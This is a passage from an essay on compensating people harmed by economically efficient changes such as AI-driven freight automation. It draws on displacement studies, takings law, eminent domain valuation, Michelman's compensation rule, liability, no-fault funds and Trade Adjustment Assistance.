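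Polinsky recognised this limit and assumed that no loss, or run of losses, would "bankrupt" a person and end their part in the "game". DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, a critique of how economists justify harmful reforms, thinks this assumption fails badly in practice. He also objects to the argument's assumption that later gains could make up for any loss, because reforms can destroy communities, self-respect and sometimes lives, and a worker who dies building a motorway cannot benefit from the next one.

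The gains also have to arrive in time. In *Everyone Gains*, published in Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan rejects the appeal to the long run even if every change benefited everyone on balance after twenty years. A driver who loses his job at 60 may not live that long. A younger driver may not be able to borrow against gains he expects in his fifties, and may have to sell his house. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, add that if AI makes jobs insecure, people will find it harder to predict their future income and will base their spending on what they earn now.

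Losses can also compound. Suppose the region has to put an incinerator either beside the drivers' homes, where it would reduce their health by a tenth, or on another site at an extra cost of $4,000 per driver. By the formula used earlier for an illness, a driver on $45,000 a year would pay $4,500 to avoid the damage, so the calculation favours the other site. After the freight reorganisation he has $30,000 and would pay only $3,000, so it favours the site beside his home. The result is the same if his loss is measured by the payment he would accept for the damage, which falls from $5,000 to $3,333. Zerbe and Scott warn of this "downward spiral", in which a poorer person's losses count for less in the next calculation.

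Caplan has a simpler objection to the claim that literally everyone gains. He pointed out on Econlib (2009) that the world has over six billion people, some of whom have very odd preferences and are already extremely satisfied. This objection doesn't apply to Hicks, who claimed only that "almost all" would gain. But anyone who defends efficient decisions this way still has to explain why the remaining people, even if only 1%, should accept their losses.

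### Workers who did not recover

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) wrote the best-known study of what happens to people after they lose a job. They used Pennsylvania's records to follow workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs in the early 1980s as their firms shrank. Five years or more later, they still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Losses were large even for those who found work in similar firms, so changing industry doesn't fully explain them. The study covers long-serving workers in a state with a weak economy, and less experienced workers in a growing region would probably lose less.

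The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the rapid growth of Chinese exports to the United States, which hit some areas much harder than others because of what their factories made. The growth levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the hardest-hit areas still had lower incomes per person and a smaller share of adults in work. In a later study with colleagues, they found that the number of jobs in these areas had recovered, mainly because young people and immigrants took jobs in services. Most of the former factory workers stayed and never made up their lost earnings.

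This evidence doesn't contradict what most economists say about trade. According to Glick and Lozada, nobody on a panel of prominent economists surveyed in 2012 disagreed that free trade's long-run gains exceed any losses. The panel could be right about the totals even if a particular machinist is permanently poorer. But the evidence counts against the claim that he will recover his losses, because one decision damaged his prospects for decades.

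Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, argues that change since 1800 has hurt blacksmiths and woodmen but raised income from about $3 a day to $137. She asks whether a person would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that harms anyone or one that allows innovation, "perhaps with a social safety net like Norway's". Almost everyone would choose the second. But most of the gain went to the blacksmiths' descendants rather than to the blacksmiths. And if the safety net is part of what makes the society attractive, her example supports compensating losers at least as much as it supports expecting later changes to make up their losses.

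### Young workers and AI

Losses from AI may last in the same way, but the evidence covers only a few years. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

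Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team still found the gap when it compared workers within the same firms and when it left out technology companies. That weakens the criticism but does not rule it out, since a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior nurses. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no such effect in Danish records, where AI chatbots had changed the earnings and hours of workers in exposed occupations by no more than 1% on average. The two studies measured somewhat different things, and an average across all workers in an occupation may not show a fall in junior hiring.

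Even if AI is the cause, young workers may recover. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession started out earning about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, but the gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten. People starting their careers can also change direction more easily than someone with twenty years in a steel mill. But recessions end, while AI systems may go on improving at the tasks that junior workers do. If so, the same people would lose repeatedly, and many efficient decisions could not be relied on to leave nearly everyone better off.

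Neil Thompson, who directs a research group on technology at MIT, said in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026) that AI's effects look fairly even across the income distribution, though some occupations will gain and others will suffer. This evenness would help the portfolio defence only if people's occupations did not also determine how they fare in the next round of changes.

### A thousandfold expansion

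The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks AI could expand resources so much that nearly everyone would be far better off under almost any reasonable division. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) called futures in which everyone gains greatly "Paretotopia", and argued that powerful people would have less reason to fight over shares if they understood that such futures were possible.

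Suppose Ada and Ben each own half of everything, and each doubling of a person's resources is worth the same to that person. Total resources then grow, and Ada can either accept half of the new total or try to take 90%. If she tries and fails, the conflict leaves her with what she had before the growth.

| Total resources | Ada's wealth if she takes half | Ada's wealth if she takes 90% | Ben's wealth if Ada takes 90% | Risk of failure at which grabbing stops being worthwhile |
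|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by half | 1.5 times as much | 2.7 times as much | 0.3 times as much | 59% |
| Grow a thousandfold | 1,000 times as much | 1,800 times as much | 200 times as much | 8% |

After the small expansion, grabbing 90% would ruin Ben, and Ada would be tempted to try unless she would probably fail. After the large one, taking half already doubles her wealth about ten times, and taking 90% would add less than one more doubling, so even a modest risk of conflict should put her off. If she succeeded, Ben would still be 200 times richer than before. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when people can see the whole expansion coming.

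One objection is that Drexler assumes a reasonable division of the gains without showing that one will come about. Ben does well in the example because he gets a tenth of the total, but someone who owns no property and lives on wages has no obvious claim to a tenth, or to anything, once machines do the work. Thompson similarly argued that everyone has one person's worth of labour to sell, which sets some limit on inequality, and that this limit weakens as more income goes to the owners of AI systems.

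Wealth also brings power. Thompson thinks that if people depend on a monthly payment, those who own the machines may gain enough political influence to end it. In a later AI Prospects article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic". He argues that defensive technology could keep people secure even from much richer neighbours, but says that this needs further study. Without such protection, Ben might own 200 times as much and still have less control over his life.

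Timing also matters. Drexler gives 3.5% a year as typical world growth. At that rate a thousandfold expansion takes 200 years, and achieving it in twenty would require about 41% a year. Drexler himself says that a series of small decisions differs from a single choice about a transformed world. Growing by half about 17 times also produces a thousandfold expansion, but if Ada considers each step separately, she faces the top row of the table every time. Drexler's article also leaves aside the disruption along the way, so it does not address the case of the driver who loses his job in the first year.

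### One AI making many decisions

The portfolio argument relies on different decisions having different winners and losers. When many people and offices decide separately, their mistakes and prejudices partly cancel. Suppose that twenty employers each reject half of the same group of equally good applicants. If they choose independently, an applicant has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being rejected by all twenty. If they all use the same AI model and it ranks the applicants in the same order each time, all twenty reject the same half. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call this "algorithmic monoculture" and have shown that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any one employer.

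Let ρ be the correlation between a person's results in any two decisions. Then n decisions even out a person's luck only as well as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.01, a million decisions count for about as much as 100 independent ones. In the earlier arithmetic, that would leave 16% of people behind, however quickly the AI worked. A planner that estimated losses from what people buy could easily produce a correlation this small, because it would undervalue the losses of the same poor people in every decision.

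Mistakes about whole projects become correlated too. In another simulation, Zerbe and Scott gave each project a 40% chance of costing more than it was worth, and on average 78% of people still came out ahead because the good projects outweighed the bad ones. But if one AI values every project by the same method, and there is a 40% chance that the method is badly wrong, there may be a 40% chance that nearly all the projects are bad.

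On the other hand, a single AI could apply the rule consistently, which Zerbe and Scott consider essential, and it could keep track of who has lost so far. They suggest using the portfolio of past projects to guide later ones, so that people who lost before are more likely to win. Suppose a region has enough staff to open one clinic a year in either of two equally large towns. Each clinic costs every resident of both towns $100. A clinic is worth $300 to each resident of the richer town if it opens there, or $290 to each resident of the poorer town if it opens there, and nothing to residents of the other town. A planner that always picks the larger gain will build every clinic in the richer town. After ten years, each resident there is $2,000 ahead and each resident of the poorer town is $1,000 behind. If the planner alternates between the towns, each resident of the richer town ends up $500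 ahead and each resident of the poorer town $450 ahead, and the total gain is only 5% smaller.

Separate agencies would find this hard, because the office that sites clinics rarely knows whom the transport office has hurt. So a single AI would probably weaken the portfolio defence if it judged each decision separately, but could strengthen it if it tracked each person's gains and losses and gave up a little efficiency to balance them. Even then, the method suits losses of about $100, which a later clinic can offset. To make up a driver's loss of $15,000 a year, the planner would have to direct a great many small gains to him, or find one very large gain.

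## Takings law: paying owners when the state takes property

A simpler remedy is to pay the driver directly. States have long paid people whose land they take for roads, railways and reservoirs. American lawyers call the rules for this takings law. The US rules come from the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1791, which ends: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation."

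Under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, the state may take property without the owner's consent, but only for a public use and only if it pays the owner just compensation. Americans call this power eminent domain, and the British call it compulsory purchase.

The European Convention on Human Rights is looser. A 1952 protocol lets states take possessions in the public interest and does not mention compensation. In 1982 the European Court of Human Rights asked whether Sweden had struck a "fair balance" between the community's interests and the rights of owners whose Stockholm property the city had earmarked for purchase, in one instance for 23 years. The court almost always finds against a state that takes property and pays nothing, but it sometimes lets a state pay less than the market price. In 1986 it upheld a British law under which tenants with long leases could buy their houses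 from the Duke of Westminster's estate for less than market value, because Parliament was trying to correct what it saw as a social injustice.

### Seizure and regulation

Courts can easily recognize a taking when the state takes all of someone's land, but they have much more trouble when it leaves the owner in place and limits what he can do with the land. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), a company had sold land while keeping the right to mine the coal underneath, even if the surface collapsed. Pennsylvania then banned mining that would make houses subside. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation counts as a taking if it "goes too far", but he did not say how far that is.

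The Court gave a fuller answer in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark, build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it. The Court said that judges should consider three factors, but not how to weigh them: the regulation's economic impact on the owner, how far it upsets the expectations behind the owner's investments, and the character of the government's action. The city won, partly because the owner could still run the station at a reasonable profit.

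Two later cases set firmer rules. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), New York had required landlords to allow cable television equipment on their buildings. The Court held that a permanent physical occupation, however small, is always a taking. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the owner had paid $975,000 for two beachfront plots before the state banned building on them. The Court held that the state must pay when a regulation removes all of a property's economic value, unless older rules of property or nuisance law already prevented the use. The majority admitted that an owner who loses 95% of the value might get nothing, while one who loses all of it gets full compensation.

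Under these rules, compensation doesn't match the size of the loss. New York's regulator had set the landlords' payment for the cable equipment at $1, while Penn Central received nothing for the loss of a tower that would have brought it at least $3m a year in rent. The Harvard law professor Frank Michelman had already collected similar contrasts in *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967). A government had to pay if it flew military jets low over someone's land, but respectable authority held that it owed nothing if the jets flew just beside the land and did the same harm. It very likely had to pay if it widened a road onto a foot of unused land, but it might not if it rerouted traffic and ruined a shop.

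The public-use requirement has been a weak limit on takings. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), a Connecticut city took houses in good repair to make way for a private development that it hoped would bring jobs. The Court allowed this by five votes to four. The development was never built, and more than 40 states tightened their laws after a public outcry. *The Myth and Reality of Eminent Domain for Economic Development* (2024) reports a survey of cities with at least 100,000 people that found surprisingly few takings of this kind in the five years before *Kelo*. Levine-Schnur and Wagner, in *Evaluation of Kelo’s Political and Economic Impact*, studied every expropriation in New York City over 29 years. They dispute that cities need formal constraints to restrain them and that such takings bring large economic benefits.

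Recent US Supreme Court rulings have mostly strengthened the rules on physical intrusion. NAHB's *U.S. Supreme Court Embraces Property Owner's Right to Exclude* (2021), from an association of home builders, describes a California regulation that gave union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a physical taking, although the organisers left each day. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), it held unanimously that legislatures must follow the same rules as officials when they attach conditions to a building permit. In an article also titled *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, from a group that litigates for property owners, Hodges and La Fetra (2025) quote the Court's test for which rules apply. The answer depends on whether the government has physically taken property, for itself or someone else, or has only restricted how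 its owner may use it.

WLF's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026) concerns a lower court's ruling that the federal government had merely regulated a water district when it redirected some of the district's water. WLF, which backed the district, thinks treating the action as regulation makes payment much less likely. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. Owners can also struggle to get their claims heard. When Texas highway barriers flooded private land, the Court declined to decide whether the owners could sue directly under the Takings Clause, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

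### Market value

American courts normally define just compensation as fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Suppose a couple have lived for thirty years in a house that would sell for $300,000. They know their neighbours and would not move for less than $380,000. If the city pays them $300,000, they are $80,000 worse off by their own valuation. Market value is usually below an owner's willingness to accept (WTA), because owners who value their homes at no more than the market price tend to sell them.

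The legal scholar Lee Fennell lists three things that market value leaves out: what the home is worth to its owner above its price, the chance to bargain for a share of the project's gains, and the freedom to decide when to sell. In 1949 the Supreme Court treated such losses as part of "the burden of common citizenship". In *Fairness and Equity or Judicial Bait and Switch* (2011), a lawyer with forty years in the field argues that courts should abandon this view.

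One remedy is to add a fixed percentage to market value. Michigan pays at least 125% of market value for a person's main home, and Missouri pays 150% for property that a family has owned for at least fifty years. *Just Undercompensation* (Lee 2016) reports a scholarly consensus that market-value compensation is too low, that this is unfair, and that such bonuses are a good way to correct it. In the example, a 25% bonus would bring the couple to $375,000, close to what they need. But it would also give $75,000 to a neighbour who was about to sell for $300,000 anyway, and owners of the most expensive houses get the biggest bonuses.

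Courts sometimes let the state pay owners less than market value. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pung v. Isabella County*, a Michigan county had foreclosed on a family's home over a tax bill of $2,241.93. The county had assessed the home at $194,400 but sold it at auction for $76,008, and the buyer resold it within 18 months for $195,000. In 2023 the Court had held that a county must return whatever an auction raises above the debt. The family wanted the difference between the debt and the home's market value, but in June 2026 the Court held that they were owed only the $73,766 left from the auction after the debt was paid, provided that the sale was fair. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that owners can usually avoid a tax sale by selling or borrowing first. He added that, under the family's rule, a county that sold a $100,000 house for $60,000 to collect a $20,000 debt would have to pay the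 owner $80,000, and so lose $20,000 by collecting the tax.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, pointed out that a state tribunal had already ruled that the family did not owe this kind of tax. In *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin called the ruling the Court's worst takings decision in a long time. Somin thinks that churches and other owners often lose value that no market price reflects, but he accepts on the same blog that this value is often so hard to measure that market value may be the least bad option.

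### What owners receive

In practice, owners may get much more or much less than market value. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, studied land that Chicago bought for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970. She estimated each property's market value from its tax assessment, its location and the prices of similar properties elsewhere in Chicago. Owners received 39% more than market value on average, but the payments transferred wealth from owners of cheap buildings to owners of expensive ones. A property worth $7,000 brought about $5,000, one worth $13,000 brought about its value, and one worth $40,000 might bring two or three times its value.

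Munch attributed this to the cost of going to court. Any case takes a lawyer a minimum number of hours, which is a large expense for someone arguing over a $7,000 building. The city could spread its costs across many similar properties. Owners of expensive buildings could hire better lawyers than the city's rules allowed it to use. Munch acknowledged that errors in her estimates of market value might have biased the results, and that the pattern might not hold where court costs differ.

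Later evidence from New York also shows that many owners get too little. *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (Chang 2010) used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners had settled with the city between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners had received less than market value. A companion study, *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang 2011), found that courts usually sided with the city. It also found that all 27 owners' claims it compared with estimated market value were higher. The owners may have been exaggerating or stating what their property was worth to them, and a court can't easily tell which.

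Garnett, in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, thinks scholars have exaggerated the problem by looking only at what the Constitution requires. Officials often avoid property that means a lot to its owners, as when planners rerouted Chicago's freeways in the 1950s to spare Catholic churches. Many also pay relocation costs, or settle for more than market value to avoid a lawsuit. But a parish can lobby planners more easily than a single tenant, so these informal protections probably help organised groups most.

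### Why owners have no veto

The usual economic case for forced sales is the holdout problem. Suppose a road worth $8m to the public needs 50 plots, each worth $100,000 to its owner. The plots are worth $5m in total, so building the road creates a surplus of $3m. If the builder has bought 49 plots and could resell them for $4.9m, the last owner can demand up to $3.1m. Every owner would like to sell last, so the road may never get built. A forced sale at market value solves this, and UConn Today describes the economist Thomas Miceli's view that it is justified when the land will have a more valuable use.

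Munch doubted that forced sales are more efficient than ordinary ones. Private developers assemble land without them, either by hiding who is buying or by paying owners for the option to buy at a fixed price and going ahead only once they have all the options. Forced sales can also destroy value. If the 50 owners in the example would need $180,000 each to be no worse off, the land is worth $9m to them, and the road destroys $1m of value. But a city that pays the market price of $5m will think it has gained $3m. Munch also noted that if the threat of a forced sale drives tenants away, prices fall, so a city may gain by delaying its purchase.

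### Michelman's rule

Michelman wanted to replace the courts' distinctions with a rule that compares three sums. The efficiency gain is the surplus under Kaldor's test, with losses measured by willingness to accept (WTA). The settlement cost is the time and effort needed to identify the losers, value their claims and pay them. It excludes the payment itself, which only moves money from one person to another. The demoralisation cost is the harm done by not paying. It includes the distress of losers and their sympathisers when they realise that nobody will compensate the losers, and the production lost because these people and others who fear similar treatment work and invest less.

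The government should go ahead only if the efficiency gain exceeds the settlement cost or the demoralisation cost, whichever is lower. It should compensate the losers if settling costs less than demoralising them. The freight example, in which the efficiency gain is $30m a year if drivers lose only pay, shows how this works. The other figures are invented:

| Efficiency gain | Settlement cost | Demoralisation cost | Michelman's rule |
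|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | $2m | $5m | Go ahead and pay |
| $30m | $8m | $5m | Go ahead without paying |
| $4m | $8m | $5m | Do not go ahead |

Michelman's definition of settlement costs includes the cost of dealing with everyone whose claim looks much the same. Settling with 2,000 drivers might cost $2m, but if their success also entitles dispatchers, mechanics and the owners of roadside cafés to claim, the cost could easily reach $8m.

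Michelman suggested that losses caused by the state demoralise people more than an earthquake does because people can live with random risks, partly by insuring against them, but stay on edge if a majority can choose to exploit them. The case for paying is therefore strongest when the loss is heavy, easy to measure and clearly different from what other people bear. It is also stronger when the project's benefits are doubtful, and when the losers get nothing from it and had too little influence to win concessions. The drivers meet most of these conditions. Their losses are large and can be measured from payroll records, though the reorganisation's benefits are not in much doubt.

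One weakness of the rule is that it protects people according to how much their treatment upsets them and others. Workers who have learned to expect nothing may lose their jobs without much protest, and if nobody else notices, they get no compensation under the rule. Michelman saw that many people would regard compensation as a matter of justice, whatever its effect on output. Drawing on John Rawls, he also proposed a test of fairness, under which a refusal to pay is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that consistently refusing in such cases would, in the long run, put people like him at less risk than consistently paying. A homeowner whose street gets a little noisier can probably see that, because he also benefits from other people's streets, but a driver probably can't if he loses his whole trade, since that happens to him only once.

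### Building on land the state will take

Full compensation can also encourage waste. In 1984 the economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed that an owner who knows that the state will pay for any building it demolishes has no reason to consider the risk of losing the land. Suppose that a warehouse costs $100,000 to build and would be worth $120,000, but there is a 30% chance that the state will take the land and knock it down. The warehouse will be worth $84,000 on average (0.7 × $120,000), so building it wastes $16,000. With full compensation, the owner gets $120,000 either way and builds it.

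More generally, if a building that costs x is worth V(x), and p is the chance that the state takes the land, then:

Net benefit to society = (1 − p)V(x) − x

Net benefit to an owner with full compensation = V(x) − x

The owner therefore builds too much whenever p is above zero. A payment that doesn't depend on what the owner builds, such as the value of the bare land, removes the problem, and so does paying nothing. English law partly addresses the problem by letting a tribunal ignore buildings that an owner put up unnecessarily to raise the payment.

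In 1986 Louis Kaplow extended the argument to changes in the law. A company deciding whether to build a polluting factory should consider the chance that the government will ban it, but won't if the government promises to cover the loss. Kaplow thought that people should treat legal change like any other business risk and buy private insurance against it. The argument also applies to the drivers. Suppose that training as a driver costs $10,000 and raises a person's pay by $15,000 a year, but AI will take over the work in six months. The training will bring in only $7,500, less than it costs, but people will still enrol if the region has promised to make up their lost pay for the rest of their careers.

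The argument has limits. Blume and his colleagues assumed that the government takes land only when it is worthwhile. But if officials ignore costs outside their budget, making them pay compensation discourages wasteful takings. An owner who expects no compensation may also rush to build before a new rule arrives. Few people can buy insurance against losing their trade, and a driver who qualified twenty years ago could not have allowed for an AI system that nobody had imagined. Compensating only people who were already driving on a date before the plan became public can limit the waste from compensation.

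### Private companies and AI developers

In the freight example, courts would reject a takings claim by the drivers against an AI developer for several reasons, even though, as in a taking, a powerful actor imposes a heavy loss on a few people for the benefit of many.

The Takings Clause limits governments. It applies to private companies mainly when a legislature lends them its power to take property. American legislatures did this for the early mills, canals and railways that Munch mentions, and Congress has done it for gas pipelines. Such a company can force owners to sell and must pay them. An AI developer that reorganises freight has no such power and doesn't need it, because it takes nobody's land. It sells cheaper transport, which the households choose to buy.

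Common-law courts have also refused for centuries to compensate people for ordinary competition. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester complained that a rival had forced down their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12, and the court gave them nothing. In 1837 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by the owners of a toll bridge in Boston after Massachusetts authorised a competing bridge beside it, although the state had caused the loss. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, identifies a surprisingly wide range of losses for which the legal system refuses takings claims outright. There is good reason to refuse compensation for competition, because the second baker in the earlier example would probably never open if she owed the first for lost income.

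A job is not usually property. If the state took the drivers' depot to build a road, the clause would require it to pay the depot's owner but not to compensate the drivers for their lost wages. Some public employees have a property right in their jobs, but this entitles them to a fair hearing before dismissal, not to payment if the state abolishes the work. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't normally protect future earnings either. Compensation for property can therefore miss the people with the strongest moral claim. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid £20m to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

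In current disputes about AI, developers are more likely to benefit from takings law than to pay under it. Musser (2026) warns in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that rules forcing developers to reveal trade secrets could be unconstitutional. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. On The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Somin calls Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for AI companies an expropriation and argues that it would violate the Takings Clause. Sanders defends the plan by saying that the companies used the work of millions of writers and artists "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". Writers often own the copyright in their work, so they are closer than drivers to owning something a court would recognise as property.

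The reasons for takings law may apply more widely than the law itself. Michelman argued that people should not have to fear that the powerful will single them out for losses, and a company whose AI can reorganise a whole region may frighten drivers as much as a government would. Having to pay compensation could also restrain a company more reliably than a state. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson has argued that governments respond to votes rather than costs, so compensation need not deter them, whereas a company that has to pay $30m a year will take that into account.

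But a company, unlike a state, can't outlaw its competitors or tax people who don't want its services, and the drivers face the same loss whether one large company or fifty small ones automate the freight. A rule based on the size of the company would compensate drivers only in the first case. A rule based on the size of the loss would treat both cases alike, but it would also make a small firm pay for ruining a single competitor. Legislators who wanted to extend compensation to private harms would have to choose between these rules or combine them, and courts would then have to decide which harms go too far, as they have with regulations since *Pennsylvania Coal*.

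## Who would pay those harmed by AI, and how

If the region decides to compensate the drivers, somebody has to find those who lost, measure each person's loss, raise the money, pay it out and decide when the payments end. The households' gain has to exceed the drivers' losses by enough to cover the costs of this work.

The drivers lose $30m a year in pay. No office will identify them perfectly, and some money will go to people who had already left the trade. If one dollar in five goes to people who lost nothing, the region has to pay out $37.5m for $30m to reach the drivers. Taxes also cost the public more than they raise, because people work less or spend money avoiding them. If the extra cost is 30 cents per dollar raised, the total cost is $48.75m. The households gain $60m, so each could still end up $11.25 a year better off.

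Let L be the total loss, e the share of payments that goes to people who lost nothing, and c the extra cost of raising a dollar. The winners' gain G can cover full compensation only if:

G ≥ L(1 + c) / (1 − e)

If we change one figure at a time, compensation becomes unaffordable when more than 35% of the money fails to reach the drivers it is meant for, when raising a dollar costs more than an extra 60 cents, or when the average driver loses more than about $18,460 a year. The last limit is the easiest to reach, because a driver who values the work itself at more than $3,460 a year already loses more than that. The earlier examples put that value at $10,000 to $25,000.

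The formula also assumes that every driver gets his money. An office that demands more proof will waste less, but if it wrongly turns away 200 drivers, the reorganisation is no longer a Pareto improvement.

Ending the payments is awkward too. If the region pays each driver the gap between $45,000 and what he now earns, a driver who finds a job at $40,000 instead of $30,000 keeps none of the extra $10,000, so he has little reason to look for it. A single payment avoids this problem. At 3% interest, $15,000 a year for twenty years is worth about $223,000 today, or $446m for all the drivers. But some drivers will recover and keep money they didn't need, while others will do worse than expected after giving up any further claim.

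### When nobody can see who lost what

Suppose that half the drivers lose $5,000 a year and half lose $25,000. The total is still $30m, but the region can't tell which drivers lose more, and everyone will claim the larger loss. Paying each driver the average of $15,000 leaves 1,000 of them $10,000 a year short. Paying each driver $25,000 costs $50m, or $65m with the cost of taxation, which is more than the households gain. If an office could observe each driver's loss, it could compensate everyone for $39m, including the cost of taxation.

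The economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman suggested a way around this in the 1980s, in their work on free trade. A government can compensate the losers without looking for them, by using taxes and subsidies to hold the prices people pay and the wages they earn at their old levels while firms respond to the new ones. In the freight example, a tax would push the price of goods back up and raise $60m, and a $30m subsidy would restore the drivers' pay. Everyone could then afford what they could before, and the remaining $30m would give each household and each driver about $30.

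The method subsidises a kind of work, so it pays whoever does that work and stops paying a driver who leaves. Pay of $45,000 also keeps attracting young people to the trade, so the region could still be subsidising 2,000 drivers in thirty years. Robert Feenstra and Tracy Lewis showed in 1994 that if workers find it costly to change industries, these taxes may leave no gain to share, and that subsidies for people who move can restore a gain. Their result is a good argument for helping drivers retrain or relocate.

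### Suing the company

Courts can make a developer, or a firm that uses its system, pay for harm. But the firm that pays doesn't always bear the cost. In the freight example only the households gain, so a company that owed the drivers $30m a year would have to charge the households about $30 more each or abandon the reorganisation.

Liability doesn't cover people whose loss is not a legal wrong. A driver injured by a driverless lorry can sue, but one who loses their job to it usually can't, because courts don't compensate people for ordinary competition.

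Lawsuits are also expensive. David Studdert and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 American medical malpractice claims. Claimants received money in 73% of the cases in which reviewers thought an error had caused an injury, and in 28% of those in which they found no error. For every dollar of compensation, lawyers, experts and courts cost another 54 cents. At that rate, getting $30m to the drivers would cost about $46m in total, even if all the compensation went to the right people.

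The best-known payment by an AI developer is Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate websites. A federal judge approved it on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). According to AI Law Wiki, the fund comes to roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. Authors had to claim by March 2026 (*$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*) but have not yet been paid. Several people have appealed (Writer Beware 2026, *Anthropic Settlement Update*), and Pawlak writes in a later article, *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026), that the first payments will come at the end of the year at the earliest.

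Anthropic's settlement with authors pays roughly the same for every book, however many copies it sold, so nobody has to measure each author's losses. It compensates authors only for piracy, because the court had ruled in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. It pays nothing for books that Anthropic bought and scanned, or for sales lost when readers turn to AI-written books.

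### Funds that pay without proof of fault

A fund can pay people without a trial over who was to blame. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, and it has paid out more than $5bn. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the people who benefit from vaccines compensate the few who are harmed. Officials keep a table of injuries, and someone who develops a listed injury within the listed time doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. People with unlisted injuries do have to prove the cause, which is often difficult.

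The rules of proof matter a great deal. A separate American programme, which covers vaccines and treatments used in emergencies, including those for Covid, requires stronger evidence than the first and doesn't pay lawyers' fees. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 Covid claims and paid fewer than a hundred. Many of the claims may have been weak, but a driver with a good claim would rather apply to the first programme.

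Nuclear power offers another model. Under a 1957 law, each American reactor owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to a fixed limit. The whole pool is about $16bn. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, and no accident has required the owners' contributions. AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe in the same way, which would protect victims if the company responsible went bankrupt. But victims could lose more than the pool could pay, and a fund for accidents would not help people who lose their jobs to AI.

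A fund for the drivers could use a similar table. It might pay anyone who had worked for a haulier in the region during the year before the plan became public, without asking whether AI caused their loss of pay. The fund could identify most of these people cheaply from payroll records, but the records would not include self-employed drivers who worked for cash, or the owner of a roadside café who lost her customers.

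### Help for displaced workers

The closest precedent for paying the drivers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a taxpayer-funded program that Congress created in 1962 for Americans who lost their jobs to international trade. According to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), it offered up to three years of training, longer unemployment benefits for people in training and, for those aged 50 or over, wage insurance. The insurance paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years. A 55-year-old driver who lost $150,000 over ten years would get $15,000 in wage insurance, or $10,000 under the cap in the program's later years. A 45-year-old would get no wage insurance.

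The economist Benjamin Hyman tested the scheme by studying the government investigators who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified. Some investigators were more lenient than others, and groups were assigned to them largely by chance, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't receive help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but the yearly benefit had disappeared by the end. Hyman suspected that technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If he is right, the gains from retraining people displaced by AI may fade too. Even so, $50,000 would replace a third of what a driver loses in ten years.

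In a 2024 study with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, Hyman compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified found work sooner, and the economists estimated that the insurance may have paid for itself. Wage insurance encourages people to take a new job because it pays only once they have one.

Congress let the scheme lapse, so nobody who lost a job after 30 June 2022 can qualify. Dynan and colleagues also point out that officials would find it harder to show that a job was lost to AI than to trade, since AI affects the whole economy. They suggest looking instead for signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs, a shrinking occupation or a large pay cut in the next job. The drivers would qualify on most of these.

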